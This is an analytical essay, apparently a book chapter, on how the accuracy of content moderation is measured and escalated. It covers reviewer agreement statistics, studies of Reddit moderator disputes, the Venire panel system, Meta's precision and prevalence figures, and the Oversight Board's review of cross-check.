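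UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* sets out a more direct proposal from a global alliance of reviewers' unions, which calls for limits on exposure and an end to all quotas for the most disturbing content. Quotas can also undo other protections. If a contractor sets aside an hour of an eight-hour shift for counselling but still expects 1,500 items, the average time for each falls from 19 seconds to under 17.

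## Checking whether reviewers agree and are right

Contractors and platforms usually check a reviewer's decision by having someone else judge the same post. This check is useful only if the two people agree more often than they would by chance and are usually right when they agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each judge the same 1,000 posts.

| | Ben removes | Ben keeps | Total |
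|---|---|---|---|
| Ana removes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ana keeps | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 posts, or 90%. But each of them keeps nine posts in ten, so they would agree on most posts without reading any. If each removed 100 posts at random, they would both remove about 10 and both keep about 810, which is 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, measures how far two people get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

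κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Their agreement also looks modest in the raw counts if you ignore the posts they both kept. Of the 150 posts that at least one of them wanted to remove, they agreed on only 50.

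A quality score can similarly overstate how well reviewers judge posts. If a tenth of the posts in a queue break the rules, a reviewer who leaves everything up matches a perfect auditor 90% of the time.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If Ana and Ben still disagreed on 100 posts but agreed to remove 450 and keep 450, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. A platform therefore shouldn't conclude from kappa alone that its spam reviewers are more careful than its bullying reviewers. A high kappa also doesn't mean that reviewers are right, because two people who misread a rule in the same way can have a perfect kappa.

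### Two moderators, one comment

Some of the best outside evidence on agreement comes from Reddit's volunteer moderators. For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues approached 20 communities, and only r/ChangeMyView accepted all their conditions. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Four of its 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, with two moderators judging each, and the pairs disagreed on about one comment in seven (the paper gives both 14% and 16%).

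The other early study, *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse* (Lucas, 2019), looked at Reddit's science community and also collected moderators' decisions and their reasons for removing comments. Lucas and two colleagues found that pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments. The moderators' kappa was 0.46, using a version that allows for more than two raters. They agreed less often than Ana and Ben, 77% of the time against 90%, but their agreement was slightly better after accounting for chance.

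The ChangeMyView moderators disagreed more with the original decisions (26% of the time) than with each other. If all these decisions were equally noisy, the two rates should be about the same. The four volunteers may think more alike than the whole team does, or the original moderators may have been more rushed. The researchers also picked many comments with unusual histories, such as those that users reported under one rule and moderators removed under another, so neither rate applies to ordinary comments.

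The same study surveyed 798 users. Over 70% of them supported four of the community's five rules, but their opinions on particular comments correlated only weakly or moderately with moderators' decisions (0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule). Users expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under the rule that direct replies must challenge the original post, but moderators had removed 80%.

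### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied real decisions on a much larger scale, using 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years from 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. People took 56% of these actions and bots took 44%, often by matching keywords.

A case counts as disputed here if two or more moderators, human or automatic, made opposite decisions on it. Disputed cases account for 578,000 actions, or 13.5% of the total. Each disputed case has at least two actions, so there are at most 289,000 such cases. That is no more than 8% of the roughly 3.7 million comments, or about one in thirteen, rather than the one case in seven that Alipour and colleagues describe.

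In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last. Nearly all of these began with a bot removing a comment and a person then approving it. Only 8% of sequences began and ended with a person. (The paper also assigns 54% of disputed actions to cases with only human moderators, which seems incompatible with the 87%. That figure may really be the share of actions that people took, since a case where a bot removes a comment and a person restores it has one action of each kind.)

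Some of the bots' mistakes are easy to recognise without a theory of values. One bot removed a comment about body fat from a self-described "europoor" because that word was on a racism filter. Another, which searched for "tren" to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched".

A reversal doesn't always correct a mistake. About 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and in at least one community the moderators filtered every comment by default. A filter that hides a comment until a person approves it is a form of deferral, so the system is working as intended when that person approves the comment, though the comment's author is still worse off if approval takes two days.

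A removal that nobody disputes may still be wrong. In political communities, bots removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one whose author was calling himself an idiot, and people rarely reversed these removals.

Disputes between people look different. To measure how hard they are, Alipour and colleagues trained a program to predict each comment's final outcome from its text. They then calculated

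log₂(probability given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

for the outcome that actually occurred. If removal has a probability of 0.5 before the program reads a comment and 0.8 afterwards, and moderators did remove the comment, the score is about 0.68. If reading the comment lowers the probability to 0.4, the score is −0.32, so the text was misleading. Comments that divided human moderators scored lower than undisputed ones, while those on which people corrected bots scored higher. Language models also did worse on the comments that divided people.

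The reasons moderators recorded are consistent with this, although only about a sixth of comments had usable ones. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which users of one community join in disrupting another, was also overrepresented among disputed cases. Whether a comment counts as either depends on what its author intended. Formatting rules, which anyone can check, caused few disputes.

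Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It could equally reflect authority, because new volunteers may hesitate to overrule the people who recruited them. The study can't separate the two explanations because it defines the last action in each case as correct. The 51-day difference is also small, given that the moderators' start dates span more than a decade.

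The 24 communities chose to publish their logs, and most are political or controversial, so they may not resemble the rest of Reddit. The data also end in November 2022, before moderators could use ChatGPT.

The larger limitation is that a log contains only the disagreements that somebody noticed. Sequences that began and ended with a person number at most 23,000, well under 1% of all comments, whereas the two smaller studies found disagreement on 14% to 23% of comments when they asked two people. The comments in those studies may have been harder, but much of the gap is probably because a second moderator rarely looks at the first one's decision.

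### Sending likely disputes to a panel

In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a system to find these hidden disagreements without having a whole team judge everything twice. They first interviewed eight Reddit moderators. Most thought disagreements were rare on their teams, though one from ChangeMyView said other moderators seldom knew about a colleague's decision.

Venire predicts how each moderator on a team would vote on a comment, using the comment and a code that identifies the moderator. It can learn from logs that record only one decision per comment, which is what most communities have. The predictions give M, the share of the team expected to favour removal, and D, the chance that two members picked at random would disagree. If M is 0.9, D is about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. D peaks at 0.5 when the team splits evenly.

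The system recommends a panel if it predicts that neither side would get the support of 70% of the team, or that at least 80% of the team would oppose the moderator's decision. The moderator can ignore the recommendation. On a panel, a set number of colleagues each vote without seeing earlier votes.

Koshy's team tested the predictions by simulation on two datasets. One was a public collection of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. The simulation picked one person's rating as the first decision. If the case went to a panel, the simulation drew a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. It then checked how often the result matched the majority of all five.

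The best strategy was to call a panel when the first decision conflicted with the predicted majority. It sent just over 30% of cases to panels and was about as consistent as sending them all. In the other, more realistic test, 34 crowdworkers applied ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, and the program had only 3,280 comments to learn from. About 60% of cases had to go to panels for the same result.

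A panel takes two votes if the first two people agree and three if they don't, which gives these ranges for the labour:

| | Cases sent to a panel | Votes per case |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | none | 1 |
| Venire, toxicity ratings | just over 30% | 1.3–1.6 |
| Venire, rudeness rule | about 60% | 1.6–2.2 |
| Panel for everything | all | 2–3 |

Even the efficient version adds at least 30% to the work of unpaid volunteers, and the total could double on the realistic task. Panels are also slow. One moderator pointed out that if a decision takes three days, the post no longer matters.

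Choosing cases by D, the predicted level of disagreement, did little for consistency because extra votes have almost no effect on the comments that divide people most. If 80% of a team would remove a comment, one moderator picked at random has an 80% chance of removing it, and the majority of a panel of three has a 90% chance. If only 55% would remove it, a panel of three raises the chance from 55% to about 57%, because the panel is nearly as likely to contain at least two members of the minority as at least two of the majority.

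Venire identifies decisions that most of the team would consider wrong, and a panel is a good way to correct those. It can also show that the team is split, in which case the useful response is to discuss the rule.

Venire isn't especially good at predicting splits. Without the raters' identities, it was right about 70% of the time on whether the five toxicity raters would divide three to two. But only 30% of comments divided them that way, so always predicting broad agreement would have been just as accurate. Venire was still useful because it ranked comments better than chance. On the rudeness rule, its 62% accuracy matched that of people who tried to guess how others would vote.

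Six moderators from other communities later tried Venire for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to ChangeMyView. Five said its predictions affected whether they called a panel, usually because the predictions differed from their own judgment. One wondered whether calling somebody a Marxist was an insult, since some people would accept the label and others would be offended. No community used Venire for real moderation in this research, so it is unclear whether busy volunteers would bother to call panels.

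### Whose votes the majority counts

A panel's majority also depends on who can be on the panel. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) examined this using most of the toxicity collection from Venire's first test. Their version has about 500,000 ratings from 16,221 Americans, who judged how toxic each comment was and whether the platform should remove it.

Demographic groups differed modestly when they judged the same comments. Women favoured removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian respondents favoured it 39% of the time and Black respondents 35%, both more often than white respondents. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents favoured it 33% of the time, and everyone else 31%.

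Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 with different demographic mixes. In the main version, one randomly chosen team member decides each comment. They measured how much the average toxicity of the remaining comments fell, as rated by each group. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team matching the US population reduced toxicity by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. A team matching the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, reduced it by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

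Proportional representation didn't equalise the results. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group on all four realistic teams, including the one that matched the population. LGB people had to make up about 40% of the team before LGB users did as well as others. When five reviewers decided each comment by majority vote, that share had to reach about 70%.

Part of the main result could come from the method. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a Black moderator might be the only Black person who had rated it. If that rating also counts as the score for Black users, the moderator will remove what the group appears to find toxic. This should affect the majority-of-five version less because most panel members hadn't rated the comment, but a program had to estimate their votes.

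The respondents were also giving opinions about removal, whereas a reviewer applies a rule. A detailed rule such as Meta's default on quantifiers should narrow the differences between groups, at least where reviewers follow it. The measure also doesn't count what people lose when their comments are removed. A group that gets less "protection" might sometimes prefer a platform that removes less.

Majority voting gives the more common reading of a post more influence. Suppose a fifth of reviewers consistently read some kind of post differently from the rest. If one reviewer decides each post, the minority's reading prevails 20% of the time. If a panel of five decides, it prevails about 6% of the time. Users get more consistent decisions because panels rarely adopt the minority's reading.

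### What Meta's precision figures measure

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people label a sample of removed items as breaking the rules or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree.

The labellers decide by majority vote, as in the Venire simulations. If each labeller independently gets 10% of clear cases wrong, a majority of three gets only 2.8% wrong. Voting helps much less with posts on which careful labellers would disagree, and it doesn't correct mistakes that all of them share. The labellers also apply Meta's rules, so a removal can count as correct under a rule that the Oversight Board thinks is wrong.

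Labelling errors can distort the precision figure considerably. Suppose labellers misjudge 5% of correct removals and 5% of mistaken ones, and report a precision of 91%. The true precision would be about 95.6%, and about half of the removals labelled as mistakes would have been correct. Labelling errors could also make precision look too high, for example if labellers knew that Meta had removed a post and were inclined to agree.

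According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This implies that about one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. In its reports on late 2025, Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content, which makes mistakes sound rarer than one in a thousand.

Both figures can be true because one is a share of removals and the other is a share of all posts. Meta says it removed less than 1% of the content that people produced in the third quarter of 2025. If it removed 1,000 of 100,000 posts with 91% precision, 90 removals would be wrong, which is 9% of removals and 0.09% of all posts.

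The smaller figure is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. A company that removes less than 1% of posts would wrongly remove less than 1% even if every removal were a mistake. The figure would also improve if people posted more harmless content, even if the decisions got no better. The 9% figure is more useful to a user whose post has been removed.

Platform-wide precision has a similar problem, because it mostly reflects the rules that lead to the most removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million items of spam with 95% precision and 10 million violent posts with 70% precision, the overall precision would be about 94%, even though three in ten removals for violence were wrong. Meta therefore estimates mistakes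 separately for each kind of harm before adding them up.

Averages over time can hide problems too. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta calls a very brief period.

Precision can be perfect even when most harmful posts stay up, because it only measures whether the removed posts should have been removed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated how often moderators in 97 of Reddit's most popular communities removed comments that broke any of eight widely accepted norms, including one against personal attacks. They removed one in twenty of these comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020.

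### When prevalence moves with the labellers

Platforms use prevalence to measure the violating content they miss. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring air pollution, and Facebook (2021) said prevalence is how it "most objectively" evaluates its progress. But measuring prevalence requires a judgment about what counts as a violation, which measuring a pollutant such as nitrogen dioxide does not.

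In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said prevalence only "appeared" to increase and, as in the previous quarter, pointed to changes in reviewer training and workflows. If that is right, measured prevalence rose by about half even though users were seeing much the same content.

A small change in judgment can produce such a large jump, because the increase amounts to only three or four extra views in every 10,000. When violations are this rare, a few borderline photographs of swimwear or breastfeeding can change the result. If one view in 1,000 breaks the rules and labellers also wrongly flag one harmless view in 1,000, the measured prevalence is about twice the true one.

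A larger sample reduces the error from chance but doesn't correct for any change in the labellers' standards. A simple random sample would need roughly 1.5 million views to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.005 percentage points. A platform can use fewer views by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and adjusting for this in the calculation, but that doesn't correct for a change in standards either.

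Facebook's nudity figure instead fell, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited language models that had closed gaps in enforcement, which may well be true. But it had announced in March that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring.

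Meta could separate the two effects by keeping a fixed set of old posts and mixing them into every quarter's sample. If the old posts start to receive different labels, the labellers' standards have moved, and Meta could adjust the trend or publish it with and without the adjustment. This check would show that the standard had changed but not which standard was better. The newly trained reviewers may be seeing violations that their predecessors missed, or they may be applying the rule more strictly than intended.

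### Error or a difference in values

Suppose 60% of reviewers remove a post and 40% keep it. The post may be confusing, with every reviewer guessing and having a 60% chance of choosing removal. Or 60% of reviewers may firmly believe the rule covers the post, while 40% firmly believe it doesn't. A single round of votes gives the same split in both cases, so neither the majority nor kappa can distinguish them.

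Having the same people judge a post twice could help distinguish reviewers who are guessing from those who are convinced. If they judged it again a month later, without remembering their answers, guessers who choose one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% would repeat their earlier decision only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Convinced reviewers would repeat theirs every time. Contractors compare reviewers' decisions with auditors' decisions, but they could also compare them with the reviewers' own earlier answers. Reviewers who contradict themselves probably need more time, more context or a clearer rule. If reviewers repeat their answers but still disagree with each other, more training is less likely to help unless it tells them which answer to give.

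Consistent answers don't prove that reviewers disagree because their values differ, since a reviewer who has misunderstood a slang word will misunderstand it again next month. The next step is to supply the missing fact and see if the answer changes. A reviewer who learns what "europoor" means in that comment will probably restore it. But two reviewers can know everything relevant about the German post that called immigrants "gang rape specialists" and still disagree about whether it condemns immigrants in general.

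It also helps to know who disagrees, because careless mistakes should be scattered across reviewers. If women, Black reviewers or people from one country are repeatedly outvoted on the same kind of post, it is hard to dismiss their votes as noise. They may be seeing a harm the others overlook, or they may want a stricter rule than the platform has chosen. Chen and Lee's data can't distinguish these explanations because their respondents had no rule to apply.

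If the disagreement is about values, the minority isn't automatically right. ChangeMyView bans accusations of bad faith, and one of its moderators explained that the team adopted the ban because so many users disagreed that such accusations were rude. Before the ban, a reviewer who allowed them would have been expressing a legitimate opinion about an open question. A reviewer who allows them now is making an error, even if many users would agree with the decision.

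Whether a dissenting vote is an error thus depends partly on whether someone with the authority to decide has already settled the point. Majority voting can hide the fact that nobody has. If a panel splits three to two and the platform records only "remove", its auditors will later mark the two dissenters' view as a mistake, and the platform will train its classifiers on the result as though everyone had agreed. Storing all five votes takes very little space and would let the policy team find the kinds of post on which reviewers repeatedly split the same way.

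## Passing hard cases to specialists and policy teams

Records of split votes are useful only if someone with the authority to settle the question looks at them. At Meta, a few teams above the ordinary reviewers have that authority. Much of what outsiders know about how posts reach these teams comes from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022. The Board asked Meta 74 questions for the opinion, and Meta fully answered 58.

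### What sends a case up

Reviewers escalate some cases because no rule fits, or because a rule fits the words of a post but gives an absurd result. One Board case concerned a post asking people to donate medicines to Sri Lanka. Read literally, a ban on asking for drugs would require a reviewer to remove such a post.

Reviewers escalate other cases because the posts could lead to harm. After riots in the UK, the Board asked Meta to make sure that posts likely to lead to imminent violence reach its in-house staff during a crisis. By the end of 2025, Meta had written a protocol under which those staff tell ordinary reviewers which kinds of post to escalate, including images. The Board also wanted fixed criteria that would activate Meta's crisis protocol automatically, but Meta refused because it wanted to keep flexibility. This is again a choice between rules and standards, this time about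 escalation. Fixed criteria will activate the protocol even when the people in charge are slow to see the danger, but they will sometimes activate it when there is no crisis.

Outside pressure can also make a platform reconsider a decision. In 2016 Facebook removed "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War, and restored it after worldwide criticism. Governments can ask Meta to review posts against Meta's rules. The Board asked Meta to check whether its responses to these requests were biased, and at the end of 2025 Meta was still assessing how.

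Finally, platforms can escalate a case because of who posted it. Meta's cross-check programme gives certain users' posts extra review before Meta removes them. At the time of the Board's opinion, the programme's specialists, called the Early Response Team, could escalate a post further if it was an extreme edge case, if it posed a significant risk "to the company or the community", or if Meta's internal teams disagreed about it. On rare occasions they sent a decision straight to global leadership, for instance when there was little time or Meta's services might be blocked.

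Under these criteria, either risk to the company or risk to the public is enough to escalate a post. Senior staff therefore receive posts that are easy to judge but awkward to remove, along with the hard cases.

### Who decides, and whether the decision spreads

In cross-check, a regional "Market Team" did the first extra review. Its members knew the language and the local context but generally could not make exceptions to the rules. The Early Response Team could make exceptions, but it had no language or regional expertise and relied on translations and notes from the Market Team. As a result, the people deciding on exceptions often couldn't read the post themselves.

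If the Early Response Team was still unsure, it consulted subject experts from the policy team, along with Meta's local public policy, communications and legal staff. The Board wanted public policy staff kept out of such decisions because they deal with governments. Meta replied that no single team's views determine the outcome, and that public policy staff help it understand the local context. Both points may be true, but a team that has to stay on good terms with a government isn't a neutral source on whether to remove a minister's post.

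Specialists make mistakes too. In a case about a human rights defender in Peru, Meta's escalation staff misread a veiled threat. The Board asked Meta to check each year how accurately it judges such threats. Meta replied that accuracy is hard to assess when each judgment depends on regional and historical circumstances. That is a fair point, but Meta could have two specialists judge the same sample separately and count how often they disagree. Without a check like this, nobody knows how much better the specialists are than the reviewers who send them cases.

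A specialist's decision may apply to one post or become guidance for many. Meta calls an exception "narrow" if it covers a single post and "scaled" if it applies more broadly, for example to a phrase. Meta's guidance may also differ from what the Board asks for after a ruling. The Board ordered Meta to remove the Polish meme containing the word "murzyn" and then asked it to add the word to its Polish slur list. Meta decided instead to treat it as a "proxy term", a word that stands for a protected group. Reviewers should now remove attacks on people described by that word, but the word alone does not break the rule, whereas a listed slur would.

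### Rules that ordinary reviewers can't enforce

Some of Meta's rules are escalation-only, which means only specialist or policy staff can enforce them. Meta marks many of them in its public rulebook as requiring additional information or context. At the time of the Board's opinion, one example was the ban on violent threats against law enforcement officers.

Meta told the Board that it has historically kept context-dependent judgments away from larger groups of reviewers because quality and consistency suffer. This fits Facebook's experience in India around 2010, when reviewers who had to rely on their own sense of what was sexual began removing pictures of kissing. An escalation-only rule lets a platform keep a standard that needs judgment without asking thousands of people to interpret it.

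The drawback is that a post can break such a rule and stay up because it never reaches anyone who can enforce it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* concerns a fake video, posted in September 2024, in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appears to recommend a gambling app. The voice does not match his lips. The video claims that an average player can earn more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver, and the download link leads to a different game. The post was viewed more than 600,000 times, and users reported it over 50 times.

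Meta bans impersonating a famous person to defraud people, but only its specialist teams can enforce the ban, after a post is escalated to them. Meta said specialists must check that the celebrity didn't really endorse the product, and that reviewers in different regions might disagree about what counts as a "fake persona". The Oversight Board accepted that some posts need such expertise but thought the post under review didn't. It asked Meta to let ordinary reviewers enforce the ban using simple signs of fakery, such as audio that doesn't match the video.

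The Board also pointed out that, under the restriction, Meta was probably leaving up a great deal of fraud to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements, although celebrities are likely to be protected already by cross-check or a personal contact at Meta. The Board searched Meta's advertising library for the app and found over 3,900 active adverts. Some of the videos showed a fake Cristiano Ronaldo, and an ordinary post showed a fake Mark Zuckerberg.

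However, the escalation-only rule can't fully explain what happened to the Ronaldo video. Meta did not prioritise the report or the appeal for human review, so neither reached an ordinary reviewer whom the rule could have restricted. The post also broke the rule against deceptive links. Meta had disabled a paid advert made from the post, but that did not trigger a review of the post itself. The case shows two obstacles to escalation. A report has to reach a reviewer, and the reviewer then has to send the post to someone else, which takes time that a quota may not allow.

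The Board overturned Meta's original decision in May 2025. In its response, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), Meta said it was still enforcing the ban only on escalation while it worked on tools to help reviewers match faces. By the end of 2025, it had clarified the ban's public wording but was still assessing whether to let ordinary reviewers enforce it.

The Board's proposal seems right for obvious fakes. Meta could let ordinary reviewers remove videos that show one of the listed signs and leave the rest to specialists. But Meta will need to update the list often, because makers of fake videos will learn to match the lips to the sound.

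### Newsworthiness and the spirit of the policy

Specialists can also leave up a post that breaks a rule. Meta has two general exceptions for this. One, the newsworthiness allowance, which it introduced after the "Napalm Girl" affair, covers posts whose value to the public outweighs the risk of harm. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, staff consider whether a post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or gives voice to a view in a current political debate. They also consider circumstances such as an election, a war or the lack of a free press.

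In one example, Colombian media shared a video of alleged police brutality in which someone in the background is heard using a slur. Meta allowed it behind a warning screen, for adults only. Another video showed Armenian prisoners of war being beaten and mocked. Meta normally removes posts that identify prisoners of war, because exposure can put them in danger. Meta allowed this one because similar footage was already available, the company had no evidence that such videos led to further mistreatment, and the video might help hold the perpetrators to account. That decision could not have been made from a list of observable features, because it depended on events outside Facebook.

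Meta publishes how often it uses the allowance:

| Year to 1 June | Decisions | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 (19%) | not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 (13%) | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 (44%) | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 (45%) | 6 |

These are tiny numbers for a company that made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in late 2021. They count decisions, and a single scaled decision may cover thousands of posts. Even so, it is hard to believe that only a few dozen questions of public interest came up in a year. Many newsworthy posts presumably disappear because nobody who could make an exception sees them.

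The politicians' share of the total has more than doubled since 2022. Meta says it doesn't presume that anything a politician says is newsworthy, and the years with higher shares included several major elections, which could explain the increase. But politicians' posts are also more likely to reach the people who can grant the exception, and the counts don't show how much each factor contributed. Meta could help clarify this by publishing how many posts its specialists considered and rejected, for politicians and for everyone else.

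The other exception, the "spirit of the policy" allowance, covers posts that break the letter of a rule but not its purpose, such as an appeal for donated medicines. A newsworthy post, by contrast, may do the harm that the rule is meant to prevent, but Meta leaves it up because of its value.

The Board has asked Meta to publish how many of these allowances it grants, and in which regions or languages. At the end of 2025 Meta was still considering how to share the information, so there is no count to compare with the one for newsworthiness. The figures could help outsiders identify rules that need rewriting, because a frequently used allowance is a sign that a rule is badly written. In a case about an Iranian make-up video for a child marriage, Meta had apparently relied on the spirit of the policy to act against a post that the policy's wording didn't cover. The Board told Meta to widen its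 definition of "facilitation" so that it would not have to do this.

### How cross-check worked

Few people outside Meta knew much about cross-check until September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents from the former employee Frances Haugen. Meta had mentioned the programme to the Oversight Board only when asked about Donald Trump's account, and the Board concluded that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Meta then asked the Board for advice on how to run cross-check.

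By the time the Board reported, the programme had two parts. The older part covered listed users, including governments, media organisations, businesses and creators. If software or a reviewer flagged a listed user's post for removal, the post stayed up while the Market Team and then the Early Response Team reviewed it. Including the original flag, a post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it. The newer part, built in 2021, could cover any user's posts. Software scored flagged posts on factors such as the sensitivity of the topic, expected views and the chance that the flag was a mistake, and put those with high scores in a queue.

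| | Listed users | Posts chosen by software |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | guaranteed | only if staff had time |
| Review by staff who could make exceptions | guaranteed before removal | rare |
| If nobody reached the post | it stayed up | Meta removed it after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts found harmless | 30–90%, depending on the period | about 70–80% |

For listed users, Meta removed a post only if every reviewer agreed that it broke a rule, and the process ended as soon as one reviewer found that it didn't. Suppose that two teams review a post, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If software wrongly flags a harmless post, Meta removes it only if both teams are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. But a post that does break the rules stays up if either team wrongly clears it, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). If all four extra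 reviews take place, that figure rises to 34%. Adding reviewers in this way therefore reduces wrongful removals but leaves more harmful posts up.

Meta knowingly chose this tradeoff, telling the Board that preventing wrongful removals was generally more important than limiting views of harmful posts, "due to the perception of censorship". That may be a good choice for a journalist in a war zone, but it is harder to defend for a celebrity's advert.

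The process was also slow. Meta aimed for the Market Team to finish within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts by users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta says posts get most of their views while they are fresh, so much of the harm had often been done by the time it removed a post.

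In the best-known example, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The posts stayed up for more than a day, and an internal review found that people had viewed the video 56 million times. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog, although the posts were a clear violation and deciding the case required no careful weighing of values.

Posts chosen by software had the opposite problem. Meta removed them if reviewers didn't reach them in time, even though most of the ones reviewed turned out to be harmless. If 1,000 unreviewed posts resembled the reviewed ones, about 700 of the removals would have been wrong. The real share was probably lower, since reviewers presumably started with the most likely mistakes. The Board still thought Meta was highly likely to be wrongly removing a significant number of posts that its own software had identified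 as doubtful.

Separately, Meta used "technical corrections" to automatically block certain penalties for certain users. It applied about a thousand a day, mostly to prevent false alarms about spam and impersonation. A classifier can mistake a publisher that posts very often for a spammer, so automatic exemptions are reasonable for narrow, recurring errors. They would be much less reasonable for a rule such as the one Neymar broke.

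### What the Board found and what Meta changed

Meta had claimed that cross-check was designed to protect human rights, but the Board concluded that it seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but it was less clear how journalists and civil society groups could get on the list. The company also couldn't show that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It relied on the overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that the extra reviewers found harmless. A high rate could mean that cross-check was catching mistakes, or that its reviewers were lenient with important people.

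The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to clear the backlog and not leave potentially severe violations up during review, saying that it already removed some extremely severe posts before review. It refused to publicly label the accounts of listed politicians and businesses, because labels might attract attackers and encourage people to game the system. It also refused to let users apply to be listed. The Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlogs for listed users and cut its list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half.

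In April 2024 Meta renamed the list-based part Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. By the end of 2025 it had introduced an automated process that selects frequent rule-breakers for re-evaluation, but only among users listed because of past wrongful removals. Regional staff could nominate people for protection before elections and similar events. Specialists from outside the teams that usually choose which politicians and officials to list were checking that list. Meta also planned to train reviewers with language expertise to apply some rules previously reserved for policy experts, which should give more of the people who understand a post the authority to apply the rule to it.

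Meta also had not separated users it protects for human rights reasons from those it protects for business reasons. It was still developing a measure of how long harmful posts spend at each stage of review, and it had not published the error rates and delays that the Board asked for three years earlier. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new programme is faster or fairer than the one the Board criticised.

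### Who gets careful judgment

When Meta briefed the Oversight Board, its cross-check program was sending about 0.01% of the posts Meta had identified for enforcement to people who could consider context and exceptions. If that percentage applies to Meta's 100 million daily enforcement attempts, that is about 10,000 posts a day. Specialists can't read every post, so a platform has to decide whose posts they read.

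A decent argument for favouring prominent people is that wrongly removing a prime minister's statement during an election affects millions of citizens, whereas few people notice if Meta removes a joke between friends. The Oversight Board accepted that a large following can indicate public interest, but didn't think it should be the only criterion.

But Meta's lists only loosely reflected the public interest. One factor in choosing users was how senior an executive would have to get involved in fixing a mistake, which measures how much trouble a user can cause the company. A dissident with 2,000 followers and no contacts at Meta would score close to zero, even if her posts were the only record of a massacre. The people harmed by a listed user's post had no special access either, and no reviewer looked at the video of the fake Ronaldo even though 50 users reported it.

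Choosing posts by their content is fairer, and Meta says software already selects the vast majority of posts that go through cross-check. But it matters more who comes first when staff are short. Suppose specialists can read 1,000 posts a day and listed users supply 950 of them. That leaves 50 places for everyone else, and on a busy day there may be none. If the platform reserves 200 places for other users, 150 listed posts go unread each day, and the backlog grows unless the platform hires more people or lets listed posts time out too. Meta said it would consider timing out listed posts during sudden surges. Timing them out routinely would at least give powerful users a reason to want a larger review team.

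A platform could also fill some of the reserved places at random from all flagged posts. Specialists would see many dull cases, but they would also learn which rules produce absurd results for people who never complain to anyone influential. In March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Board how they could extend the programme to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Extending it is an improvement only if the number of specialists grows with the number of users covered.

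### Flagged conversations with a chatbot

Companies that run chatbots also escalate cases from software to people, but these cases can end with a call to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Canadian technology policy clinic CIPPIC says the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed eight people, including five children at a local secondary school, and then herself.

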